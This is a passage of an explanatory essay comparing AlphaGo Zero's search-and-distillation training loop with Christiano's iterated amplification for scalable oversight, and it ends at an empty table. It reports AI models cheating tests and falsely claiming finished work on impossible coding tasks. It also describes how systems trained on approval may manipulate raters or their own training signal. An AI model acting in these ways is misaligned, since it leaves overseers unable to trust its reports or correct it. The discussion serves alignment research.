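# AlphaGo Zero as a working analogue of iterated amplification and distillation

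## The supervision problem and the terms needed to follow the comparison

AlphaGo Zero is a program that learned the board game Go by repeating two steps. A search through possible moves improved on a neural network's judgement, and the network then learned to reproduce the search's choices. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in a 2017 blog post, *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, that a loop with the same structure could train AI systems that are powerful and aligned, meaning they pursue the aims people intend for them.

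DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero on 18 October 2017, and Christiano's post followed a day later. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) reported that the program began with random play and studied no human games. After three days, it won all 100 games against the earlier version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Christiano saw in this result a possible way to train a system on work that its teachers cannot judge.

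### The supervision problem

Training a machine-learning system requires a training signal, which is some way to tell the system's good outputs from its bad ones. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where this signal comes from. The signal for Go is algorithmic, because a computer can work out who won a game. A person can provide the signal for labelling a photograph or driving a car, either by demonstrating the task or by rating the result. Other tasks are "beyond human scale", meaning that one person can neither do the work nor take in enough of it to judge how well a machine has done it. The paper's examples include making economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network.

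Suppose a ministry asks an AI system for a forty-year pension reform. The plan runs to 900 pages of population forecasts, tax schedules and assumptions about how people will respond. An experienced official reads it and finds that the argument is clear, the sources she checks hold up, and the totals balance. But she misses a false assumption somewhere past page 600, that people who retire later will go on saving as before, and because of it the fund will run short in year 32. She gives the plan a high mark, and training on that mark makes similar plans more likely. She would have given a lower mark to a sounder plan that read less smoothly. Training can go wrong in this way even when everyone involved is careful and honest.

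She could wait to see how the reform turns out, but Christiano and his co-authors point out that learning from feedback over such long periods is very slow. Developers therefore tend to use a short-term stand-in, such as user satisfaction, that usually correlates with what they want. A system that maximises satisfaction scores hard enough may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

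Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call work of this kind "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success. That alone need not be a problem, since people reliably recognise a bus in a picture even though they can't state exactly what makes it one. Supervision becomes difficult when human judgement is systematically wrong, because training on approval then removes only the errors that reviewers catch, and the remaining ones are the hardest to find. Science has often recovered from shared misjudgements because later experiments exposed them, as happened with the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. Bowkis and colleagues worry about cases without a safe second try, above all the decision to deploy a powerful AI system that its developers wrongly believe to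 be aligned.

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that supervise AI systems on work people cannot reliably judge unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions that differ in emphasis. The first, from Amodei and colleagues in 2016, concerns making good use of a limited amount of human attention. The second, from Bowman and colleagues in 2022, concerns supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. Either problem can occur without the other. A reviewer may be able to understand every line of a program but not have time to read a million lines, while the official with the pension plan misses the flaw despite having enough time.

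Christiano's proposal, iterated amplification, belongs to this family. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes it and a related method, recursive reward modelling, as splitting a hard evaluation into simpler parts that people can supervise and recombine. In debate, another member, AI systems argue opposing sides of a claim before a human judge. These ideas date from 2017 and 2018, but according to *Comprehension Audits*, there was no documented case as of October 2026 of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production.

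### Policy, value and search in a small game

The comparison with Go uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. A game as simple as tic-tac-toe can illustrate these terms.

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each move in a given position. A beginner's policy might give every empty square the same probability. A reward is a number the learner receives for how well it did. Here it can be +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, given only when the game ends. A value estimate is a prediction of that reward from a position in the middle of the game. The estimate can be wrong, but the reward itself cannot, because the rules of the game define what winning is.

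Take this position, with X to move:

```
X | O | .
. | X | .
. | . | O
```

There are five empty squares, so the beginner's policy gives each of them 20%. Tree search means looking ahead by trying each move, each reply, and each answer to that reply, then comparing the resulting positions. If X takes the middle square on the left, X has two in a row both down the left column and across the middle. O can block only one, and X completes the other. The bottom-left corner wins in the same way, and none of the other three squares forces a win. A search only three moves deep therefore changes the policy to 50% on each of the two winning squares and raises the value of the position for X to +1.

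Tic-tac-toe has only 255,168 possible games, so a computer can follow every branch to its end. In a larger game, the search has to stop early. The value estimate replaces the part of the game that the search didn't reach, and the policy directs the search towards the moves most worth examining. AlphaGo Zero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows the tree one branch at a time, guided by a neural network.

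Self-play supplies the training data. One system plays both sides, and each finished game yields a series of positions and the game's result. The learner always has a suitable opponent, since its opponent improves as fast as it does.

### Why Go is hard to search and easy to score

Go is a game of perfect information, meaning both players see the whole board. Every such game has an optimal value function, which gives the outcome of each position under perfect play. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) note in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that a computer could in principle find this function by recursion. This is quick for tic-tac-toe but impractical for Go, whose board has 361 points, each of them empty, black or white. Tromp and Farnebäck (2016) put the number of legal positions at about 2 × 10^170 in *Combinatorics of Go*. Counting them took a large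 computing project that ended in January 2016.

Looking even a few moves ahead takes a lot of computation too. A Go player typically has around 250 moves to choose from, so three moves of lookahead lead to more than 15 million lines of play, compared with at most 504 in tic-tac-toe. It is also hard to tell who is ahead when the search stops. All stones are alike, so players can't add up piece values as they can in chess, and whether a large group is captured may depend on a fight twenty moves away.

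A finished game is easier to judge. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. They gave the program complete knowledge of the rules, including how to score a final position. A game ended when both players passed or after 722 moves. For training they chose Tromp–Taylor scoring, under which each side counts its stones and the empty points that only its own stones can reach. The Chinese, Japanese and Korean conventions do not always give a definite score if play stops before the players have settled their boundaries, as happens when a program begins with random moves. So even in Go the designers had to choose their scoring rule with some care. With that rule, a few lines of code could settle the result of any game, even if the play was far beyond human understanding.

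Go suited the loop because good moves are hard to find, which leaves a lot to learn, and the outcome of a game is easy to check. The pension plan is also a hard problem, but its outcome is not easy to check.

### Amplification and distillation

Someone who does not know 17 × 24 at a glance can work it out by adding 17 × 20, which is 340, and 17 × 4, which is 68, to get 408. Every step uses something the person already knew. This is an example of amplification, which means using extra computation, usually many calls to a model, to get a better answer than one call gives.

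After enough practice, the person sees 17 × 24 and immediately knows that it is 408. This corresponds to distillation, which means training a fast model to reproduce the output of a slower, amplified process. The fast model doesn't have to reproduce the intermediate steps.

The gain comes from repetition. A person who has memorised 17 × 24 can use it as a single step in 1,724 × 24, which is 40,800 plus 576, or 41,376. The slow method can then solve larger problems with the same effort, and its new results can be memorised in turn. In the tic-tac-toe example, the search is the amplification, and distillation means training the policy to put 50% on each winning square without any search. When a later search reaches that position at the end of a longer line, it can recognise the win and stop. Christiano describes the fast policy as chasing a moving target, because each improvement in the policy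 also strengthens the process it is learning from.

Christiano proposed replacing tree search with human-guided deliberation for questions outside games. A person splits a question into easier subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly.

Arithmetic also shows how the loop can fail. If the person slips while adding and memorises 398, they will recall the wrong answer instantly, with no visible working, and carry the error into every later sum that relies on it. A pocket calculator would expose the mistake, so much depends on whether the task has a similar check.

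### Capability and aims

A system can become better at a task without coming closer to what its users want. Its capability is how well it can bring about results, and its aims are the results it works towards. The system that wrote the flawed pension plan might have been trying to help future pensioners but not been capable enough, or it might have been very capable and learned to produce whatever officials approve. The plan could look the same in either case, but more training would help in the first and might do harm in the second.

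Current models give some reason to distinguish the two. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports on models from the spring of 2026. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. These tasks had no honest solution, so the figures are weak evidence of how often models behave this way in ordinary work. They do show that a skilled system may try to get past the check when it cannot do the task.

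In Go, the distinction between capability and aims hardly arises. The designers wanted a program that wins and rewarded it for winning, so every gain in skill brought it closer to what they wanted. AlphaGo Zero's record is therefore strong evidence that the loop can produce capability, but much weaker evidence about the aims it produces, since the program had no opportunity to acquire the wrong ones.

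Christiano acknowledged that tree search in pursuit of a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. A commenter explained that the search maximises whatever goal its designers wrote down, and strongly maximising an imperfect goal leads away from the one they intended. Christiano hoped for a different kind of amplification. If a policy starts out close enough to aligned, letting it "think longer" might make it both smarter and more aligned, much as a well-meaning person often behaves better after reflection. He offered this as a possibility to investigate, and Go could not test it.

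Whether the comparison supports that hope depends on whether amplification improves answers, whether distillation preserves what matters, and what keeps the loop tied to the right goal. Lookahead clearly helps in a board game, but a person who divides the pension plan among a hundred assistants may still miss a flaw in how the parts fit together. After distillation, a fast model can match the slow process on every training example but differ from it elsewhere, in skill or in aims. Another reader of Christiano's post thought that making this step safe was the hardest challenge in the whole approach. As for the goal, AlphaGo Zero's method reinforces a training signal that already exists, as OpenAI put it in a summary of iterated amplification, whereas Christiano's has to build its signal as it goes. A game of Go ends with a winner even when both sides play badly, but a chain of questions and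 answers about pensions ends when the person in charge is satisfied.

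## How AlphaGo Zero trains itself

AlphaGo Zero's neural network starts with random settings and improves by repeating a cycle of search, self-play and training. Silver and colleagues ran this cycle without human intervention for about three days in one experiment and about forty in another.

### The network

The network takes in a position as a stack of 17 grids, each 19 × 19. Eight grids mark the current player's stones in the present position and the seven before it. Another eight do the same for the opponent, and the last one shows whether Black or White is to move. The past positions matter because Go forbids repeating an earlier position, so the current board alone doesn't always determine which moves are legal.

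For each position, the network gives two outputs. The policy, p, is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The value estimate, v, is a number between −1 and +1 that predicts the result for the player to move. A value of +0.4 corresponds to a 70% chance of winning, since 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

Earlier versions of AlphaGo used one network to choose moves and another to evaluate positions. To help judge who was ahead, they also used rollouts, which are fast, rough games played from a position to the end. AlphaGo Zero has a single network and, as Silver and Hassabis explain, relies on the quality of that network instead of rollouts to evaluate positions.

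### One training cycle

On each turn, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves through the search tree, choosing for both players, until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates this position once, and the program adds it to the tree. For every move on the path, the program then updates the number of simulations that have taken the move and the average value of the positions they reached. A full search therefore takes about 1,600 calls to the network, while playing straight from p would take one.

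After the simulations, the program counts how many times it tried each of Black's possible moves and divides each count by the total to get the search probabilities, π. It picks a move using π, keeps the part of the tree below that move, and searches again for White.

At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner. The program labels every position with the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. It then stores each position with its π and z.

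Training draws positions at random from the most recent 500,000 games. It adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities, p, closer to the search's probabilities, π, and its predicted outcome, v, closer to the game's actual outcome, z. The search is the amplification step, which uses 1,600 calls to the network to turn p into a better policy. Training is the distillation step, which teaches the network to approximate that policy in one call.

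### How the search divides its effort

Because 1,600 simulations can't cover even the next few turns of a Go game, the program needs a rule for deciding which moves deserve attention. At each step down the tree, a simulation takes the move with the highest score:

```
Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(s,a))
```

Here s is a position and a is a move from it. Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. P(s,a) is the prior, the probability the network gave the move before any search. N(s,a) is the number of times simulations have taken the move, and "total visits" is the sum of those counts over all moves from s. The constant c sets the weight of the second term.

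The first term directs simulations to moves that have turned out well. The second is a bonus for moves to which the network gave a high prior probability but which the search has not examined much. The bonus shrinks as the search visits a move more, because N(s,a) is in the denominator, and grows slowly for a neglected move as the search visits others. The priors matter most early in a search, and the averages matter most later.

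DeepMind set the balance with an automatic tuning procedure, which chose the search settings that gave the best self-play results with a network from a preliminary run.

### An example with three moves

Suppose a position has three legal moves. The network gives them priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so it favours the first. But the positions they lead to have values of −0.2, +0.4 and 0 for the player choosing, so the second move is the most promising. To keep the arithmetic short, assume these values stay the same on every visit. In a real search, each return visit would go one position deeper and might change the average. Let c = 1, let Q = 0 for unvisited moves, and let the highest prior break the tie at the start.

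| Simulation | Score of move 1 | Score of move 2 | Score of move 3 | Move taken | Visits so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 2 | 1, 2, 0 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 2 | 1, 3, 0 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 2 | 1, 4, 0 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 2 | 1, 5, 0 |
| 7 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 1 | 2, 5, 0 |
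| 8 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 2 | 2, 6, 0 |
| 9 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 2 | 2, 7, 0 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 2 | 2, 8, 0 |

The first simulation tries move 1, which the network prefers, and finds a poor position. In the second, move 1 scores −0.2 + 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.10, while move 2 scores 0 + 0.3 × 1/1 = 0.30, so the search switches to move 2. Move 2 turns out to be good and keeps its lead until the seventh simulation, when its bonus has shrunk so far that the search tries move 1 again. The result is as bad as before.

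The visits of 2, 8 and 0 give search probabilities of 0.2, 0.8 and 0. The training target for the second move is therefore 0.8, up from its prior of 0.3. The program computed this higher target by looking one step ahead and applying its own value estimates, with no outside information about which move was better.

Suppose the network learns this target exactly and the same position comes up again. With priors of 0.2, 0.8 and 0, all ten simulations go to the second move. A real search could use all ten to explore what happens after that move, which is how a better policy makes the search stronger.

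The same example shows how the search can overlook a good move. The third move got no visits in ten simulations. With its original prior of 0.1, it would have had its first visit on the 24th, but with a prior of zero it would never get one. If the network had badly undervalued that move, the search could not correct the error without visiting it. To prevent this, the program mixes random noise into the priors at the start of each search, giving the noise a weight of 25% and the network's probabilities 75%. Any move may then be tried, and the search still favors better moves once it has evaluated the positions that follow.

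For the first 30 moves of a game, the program picks moves in proportion to their visits, so in the example it would play the second move 80% of the time and the first move 20%. After that, it always plays the most visited move. The early variety exposes the network to many kinds of game.

### What the network learns from

Training reduces a single number, the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets:

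```
(z − v)² − π · log p + regularisation
```

The first term is the squared error of the value estimate. If the network gives +0.4 and the player wins, the error is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. If the player loses, it is (−1 − 0.4)² = 1.96. Over many similar positions, the total error is smallest when v equals the average result, so this term pushes v towards the true chance of winning.

The second term compares the policy with the search. The expression π · log p is the sum, over all moves, of the search probability times the logarithm of the network's probability. In the three-move example, with natural logarithms, the term starts at 1.07. It would fall to 0.50, its lowest possible value, if the network's probabilities matched the search exactly. A move adds the most to the term when the search visits it often but the network gives it a low probability.

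Regularisation is a small penalty on large values of the network's parameters, equal to 0.0001 times the sum of their squares. It discourages the network from memorising its training positions, which would make it worse at judging new ones.

The search probabilities π are a more detailed training target than the game result z. A 200-move game gives 200 separate versions of π, one for each position, but only one result. Every position where the winner was to move gets z = +1, including those just before the winner made a serious mistake, so the network has to average over many games to learn which positions are good. However, π depends on the network's own value estimates, and only z brings in information from outside the program.

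Even z is not always exact. To save computation, the program resigns games it judges lost, so those games never reach a final position that can be scored under the rules. Silver and colleagues therefore disabled resignation in 10% of games and used the results to adjust the resignation threshold automatically, keeping the share of resigned games that the program could have won below 5%. Most of the labels for resigned games were right because the designers could check a sample against the real result.

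### Search as a way of improving a policy

Silver and colleagues describe the search as a "powerful policy improvement operator", a procedure that takes a policy and returns a better one. The phrase comes from policy iteration, a classic reinforcement learning method that alternates two steps. Policy evaluation estimates how well the current policy does from each position. Policy improvement uses those estimates to build a new policy, in the simplest case by always choosing the move with the highest estimated value.

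AlphaGo Zero uses search both to improve the policy and to evaluate the improved policy. Search improves the policy by turning p into π. The program then plays whole games using search and records who wins, so v learns to predict the results of play with search, which is much stronger than play by the network alone. Training then adjusts the network to match π and the recorded winners as closely as it can represent them.

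In the three-move example, a player who followed the priors would get an average value of 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0 = 0, which corresponds to winning 50% of games. A player who followed the search probabilities would get 0.2 × (−0.2) + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.28, which corresponds to winning 64%.

This depends on accurate value estimates. Suppose the second move actually leads to a position worth −0.6, but the network values it at +0.4. The search would still give the move eight of the ten visits. Following the search would then yield −0.52 on average, compared with −0.30 for following the priors, so searching would make the player worse. In the games that follow, the program would lose about 80% of the time from that position, and training on z would lower v towards −0.6. The next search would then give the move fewer visits.

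For this reason, Silver and colleagues write that the search "usually" selects much stronger moves, and do not guarantee this for any single position. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) note in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that this family of search methods converges on the value of perfect play in two-player games as the number of simulations grows. But 1,600 simulations are far from that limit in Go.

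Averaging also helps explain why the search works in practice with an imperfect network. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) compares the search with the method most strong chess programs used at the time. That method assumes the best play by both sides and passes a single position's value up the tree, so one large error can decide the move. AlphaGo Zero's search averages over many positions, and their errors tend to cancel out. Averaging over more positions will not help, though, if the network overrates the whole class they belong to, because errors in the same direction do not cancel.

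Silver and colleagues mention earlier work by Guo and others, who trained a network to copy the output of a tree search on Atari video games. That search did not use the network, so it never improved, and the network could at best match it. AlphaGo Zero's search does use the network, so it improves as the network improves.

### Training runs and match results

AlphaGo Zero runs three processes at the same time. One plays games, one trains the network, and one tests whether the newest network is good enough to use. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far, both with full search. Only if it wins more than 55% of those games does it start generating the training games. An equally strong network would pass this test only about 2% of the time, so a bad update is unlikely to spoil the data for the next round.

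Silver and colleagues carried out two full runs from random starting points:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | About 3 days | About 40 days |
| Size of network | 20 residual blocks | 40 residual blocks |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Training steps, with 2,048 positions each | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| Match result | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

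A residual block is a group of network layers with a shortcut around it, which makes very deep networks easier to train. The best network so far played 25,000 games in each round, so the first run, with about 4.9 million games, amounted to about 196 rounds.

AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, trained for several months. AlphaGo Zero overtook it after 36 hours of training. For the 100-game match between them, DeepMind used the time limits from Lee Sedol's match, two hours for each player. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with 4 of Google's TPU chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48 across many machines.

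The longer run produced an even stronger player. AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185. AlphaGo Master's rating was 4,858 and AlphaGo Lee's was 3,739, while AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, stood at 3,144. A lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. With its lead of 327 points over AlphaGo Master, AlphaGo Zero would be expected to win about 87 games in 100, close to the 89 it won in the actual match.

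AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design than AlphaGo Lee, so these scores alone do not show how much of its strength came from the training loop. To measure the effect of the design, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same fixed set of games. Using residual blocks added over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. A large part of the 100–0 result may therefore come from the network design.

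The match against AlphaGo Master is a closer test of how doing without human knowledge affected the program. Master used the same learning algorithm and network architecture, but it began by training on human games and kept the hand-designed inputs and rollouts of AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Zero used none of these, yet it beat Master, which had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals in January 2017.

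To compare self-play with learning from people, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict moves in human games from an online Go server. On a separate set of professional games, this network predicted 54.3% of the moves correctly, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network from the three-day run. But AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training, so copying experts more accurately did not lead to better play. The human games were a fixed target, whereas the search that AlphaGo Zero copied became stronger as its network improved.

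After three hours of training, the program concentrated on capturing stones, as a human beginner does, and after 19 hours it had learned to use influence and territory. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, then began to favor new variations. It was slow to learn ladders, which are chases across the board that human beginners learn early. A ladder can run for dozens of moves with only one sensible choice at each turn. People can follow it by repeating a simple pattern, but a search that spreads its effort over many moves may stop before the ladder ends.

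### Expert Iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber arrived at the same loop independently. Their paper, *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, presented a method called Expert Iteration in May 2017, five months before DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. A slow expert plans by tree search, and a fast apprentice, a neural network, learns to imitate it. The apprentice then guides the expert's next search.

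The group's blog post, *Learning From Scratch by Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning*, compares search to a chess player who has hours to think, and the network to the same player in a blitz game, where she relies on recognising positions similar to those she has studied. The network must generalise in the same way because it will rarely see exactly the same position twice.

They tested the method on Hex, a game in which one player tries to connect the top and bottom of the board and the other the left and right. Hex has simpler rules than Go and never ends in a draw. On a 9 × 9 board, their program won 75% of its games against MoHex, which had won every Hex tournament at the Computer Games Olympiad since 2009. MoHex used mathematical results about the game and had learned partly from human play, while the new program started with only the rules and was still improving when training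 stopped.

The group also trained a network through self-play without any search, much as the first AlphaGo had refined its policy, and found this considerably less effective than training with search. They suggested that this was because ordinary self-play reinforces a move if it beats one particular opponent, the current network, whereas a tree search looks for replies that would refute the move, so a move that survives has held up against many possible opponents. The Hex results are consistent with this explanation but don't rule out others.

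In Expert Iteration, the value network estimates how often the apprentice would win without search. AlphaGo Zero's value estimate predicts the result when both sides use search, so it reflects stronger play. Expert Iteration's Hex program also kept an older search formula and added a bonus for moves that the apprentice favoured. Both programs worked, which suggests that the loop does not depend on a particular search formula or on the rules of Go. But Hex is also a board game with a definite winner, so it adds little evidence about tasks that lack a clear outcome.

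Anthony, Tian and Barber took their title from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which contrasts quick intuition with slow, deliberate reasoning. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, likewise compares neural networks to intuition and planning to deliberation. It adds that no one knows how similar the artificial and human thought processes are.

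### AlphaZero and MuZero

DeepMind next removed the parts of the method that were specific to Go. AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues described in December 2017, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with the same algorithm and nearly the same settings, using a separate network for each game. Because chess and shogi can end in draws, the result z could be 0 as well as +1 or −1, and v predicted the average result.

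A Go board can be rotated or reflected without changing the game, so AlphaGo Zero could get eight training examples from each position. Chess lacks these symmetries, so AlphaZero did not use them. AlphaZero also dropped the 400-game test for new networks and used the latest one. It ran 800 simulations per move in training, down from 1,600.

AlphaZero played 100 games against a leading program in each of chess, shogi and Go, and won all three matches. Against the chess program Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew 72. Against the shogi program Elmo, it won 90, drew 2 and lost 8. In Go, it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. A year later, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported a fuller evaluation that confirmed and updated these results. The loop evidently worked without the test games and the symmetries, using only the search, the network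 trained to copy it, and the result of each game.

AlphaZero still needed the rules during its search to determine which moves were legal, what position each move led to, and when a game was over. MuZero (Schrittwieser et al., 2019) replaced the rules in the search with a learned model. One part of its network turns the current board or screen into an internal summary. A second part predicts how a move would change that summary and what reward would follow, and a third gives a policy and a value. The search runs entirely on these predictions, except that the game still provides the list of legal moves in the current position.

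MuZero's internal summary only has to support good predictions of rewards, values and search probabilities, so it need not look like a Go board. In Go, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's performance even though it had to learn how the game worked. It also set a new record on a collection of 57 Atari games, beating the previous best program in 42 of them.

In Go, MuZero continued to gain from searches up to a hundred times longer than those it had trained with. On Atari games, the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. "Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model" suggests this may be because MuZero's learned model was less accurate on Atari.

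Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested how much search contributed to learning. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, they replaced MuZero's training method with a standard one that learned without search, and the program improved more slowly and ended with a much lower score. With search, it learned an effective policy even with only six simulations per move, fewer than the eight actions available, so a modest improvement at each step was enough provided that training could repeat it.

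For board games, MuZero's value target was still the final result. Atari games can last half an hour and give points along the way, so for those the target was the points MuZero scored over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of what would come afterwards. As play went on, points that the game actually awarded replaced the estimated ones. MuZero could learn a substitute for the rules because it could keep comparing its predictions with what happened in the game.

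## How iterated amplification is meant to train an aligned system

Christiano worked out most of iterated amplification between 2014 and 2016, before AlphaGo Zero existed. Nobody can write down an exact goal for a powerful AI system, so he looked for something else it could follow. Each of his early proposals left a problem that a later one tried to solve.

### Approval in place of a goal

In most AI safety work at the time, researchers assumed that advanced systems would pursue goals and asked how to give them good ones. Christiano thought this was dangerous because a system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to resist correction and to hide the mistake from the people who could fix it.

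In December 2014, Christiano described an alternative with a person named Hugh and an AI system named Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called this approval-directed behaviour and called Hugh the overseer.

Hugh only has to judge the next step, not describe a good future for the world. His mistakes should also do less damage. If he is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will do careless work, and Hugh will probably notice. A system that had learned a careless version of Hugh's goals might instead work hard against him.

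Hugh's ratings should also reflect what is at stake. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it is sound. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for driving across and 0.01 for a detour, so it drives across. If Hugh instead gives the detour 0.995 whether or not the bridge is sound, and gives 0 to driving onto a bridge that collapses, Arthur takes the detour.

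But Arthur's decisions can only be as good as Hugh's judgement. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are strong, even when it could find better ones. One reader pointed out that a search through enough possible actions would find some whose descriptions manipulate Hugh into approving them. Approval is a safe guide only if the overseer is smarter than the process that proposes the actions, and an unaided person would not be smarter than a very powerful system.

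Christiano proposed bootstrapping. A weak agent can oversee a slightly smarter one by thinking for a long time. The smarter agent can then oversee the next in the same way, and so on.

### HCH, an ideal overseer

In January 2016, Christiano defined an overseer that such a process might approach. *Humans consulting HCH* describes a person, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", so the name is recursive, like the consultation it describes.

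If each copy of Hugh asked ten questions and the chain stopped after ten levels, answering one question would take about 11 billion copies. Nobody could run this process, but it can serve as a definition. Christiano thought it was the best available way to specify a person's enlightened judgement precisely, and it doesn't require anyone to list the person's values. In a stronger variant, Hugh can also return to a copy he consulted earlier, and that copy remembers the exchange.

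A real system would have to approximate HCH. One version replaces the perfect copies with the predictions of a learning algorithm. A comment on *Humans consulting HCH* explains how to build this in stages. The algorithm first learns to predict Hugh on his own, and each later stage learns from the one before. The full version is the limit of this series, and reaching it would take infinitely many training runs.

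Another version uses reinforcement learning to maximise the evaluation given by a person who can consult the system. Neither version can be more capable than the learning algorithm it uses. Christiano guessed that the reinforcement learning version, but not the prediction version, would match that algorithm's ability. He also saw a conflict between ability and safety, because the more cautious Hugh is about what he will ask and accept, the more likely the system is to reflect his interests, but the less it can do.

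### One step of improvement

HCH is an end point, and Christiano still needed a way to get there from a weak model. In October 2016, he posed the problem of capability amplification, which is to use one policy, A, to implement a better policy, A⁺. The process may run A many times, include a person thinking about the problem, and be extremely inefficient. Christiano suggested that if A runs in one second, the process could take a day, which is enough time for up to 86,400 consecutive runs.

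His example was the question of whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. The model can supply the relevant facts separately but can't combine them to answer the question. A person first asks it how to measure solubility, and learns that the measure is how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams) and how much sugar (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble.

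Repeating the step may or may not lead to high ability. Christiano called a policy reachable if a chain of amplifications leads to it from a policy that does nothing. He used the term "obstruction" for a level of ability that no amplification can get past. As a possible example, he imagined asking for a very good textbook on general relativity when the person in the process has one day to work and has never seen calculus. Perhaps no copy of this person could learn the theory in a day. The copies would then have to write correct sentences about it together, with each understanding only part of it. Christiano thought this sounded hard, and further rounds would not remove the difficulty, because each round is equivalent to a larger arrangement of the same one-day workers.

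ALBA, a scheme he published in 2016, combined amplification with training. In March 2017, he set out the general strategy behind it. Training turns a slow, capable overseer into a fast agent that is somewhat weaker. With training alone, each agent would teach a weaker one, so ability would decline with each generation. Amplification reverses the decline by using many runs of the fast agent to make a slow but more capable overseer.

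### The algorithm

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post that summarises Christiano's scheme, reduces it to a few lines:

```
A ← a model with random settings
repeat:
    A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))
```

H is a person, and A is the current model. Amplify(H, A) is the person working with many copies of A, and Distill trains the model that becomes A in the next round.

The person stays the same from round to round, and only the assistants improve. In the first round, the assistants give random answers, so the person ignores them and the first useful model learns from an unaided human. Each later model learns from the person working with the previous model's help.

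*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines imitative amplification, the most straightforward version of iterated amplification, as repeatedly training a model M to imitate a human who has access to M. The full proposal adds intermittent oversight, in which the human with access to M also inspects M whenever training changes it.

In practice, developers would probably keep training a single model rather than start a new one each round. Christiano expected this to be more efficient but also riskier. If the model helps produce its own training signal, it might learn to manipulate that signal to reward further manipulation. To reduce this risk, he suggested the person could sometimes work without the model or consult an older version of it.

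Christiano also estimated how much extra compute would be acceptable. Suppose learning from an overseer takes 10% more compute than ordinary training, training calls the amplified overseer once for every 10,000 runs of the model, and each call uses as much compute as 1,000 runs. The calls add another 10%, for a total overhead of 20%, which he said he would be happy with.

### One question through two rounds

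Christiano and colleagues illustrate the method with a choice between two designs for a public transport system. People may judge the designs badly, and the results of the choice take ten years to appear.

Suppose a city has to choose between a tram line and express bus lanes. The current model can estimate a single quantity, such as the cost of building a tram line, by finding similar projects. It can't yet compare two designs. The figures below are invented.

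| Round | Question for the person | Subquestions, with the model's answers | Person's combined answer |
|---|---|---|---|
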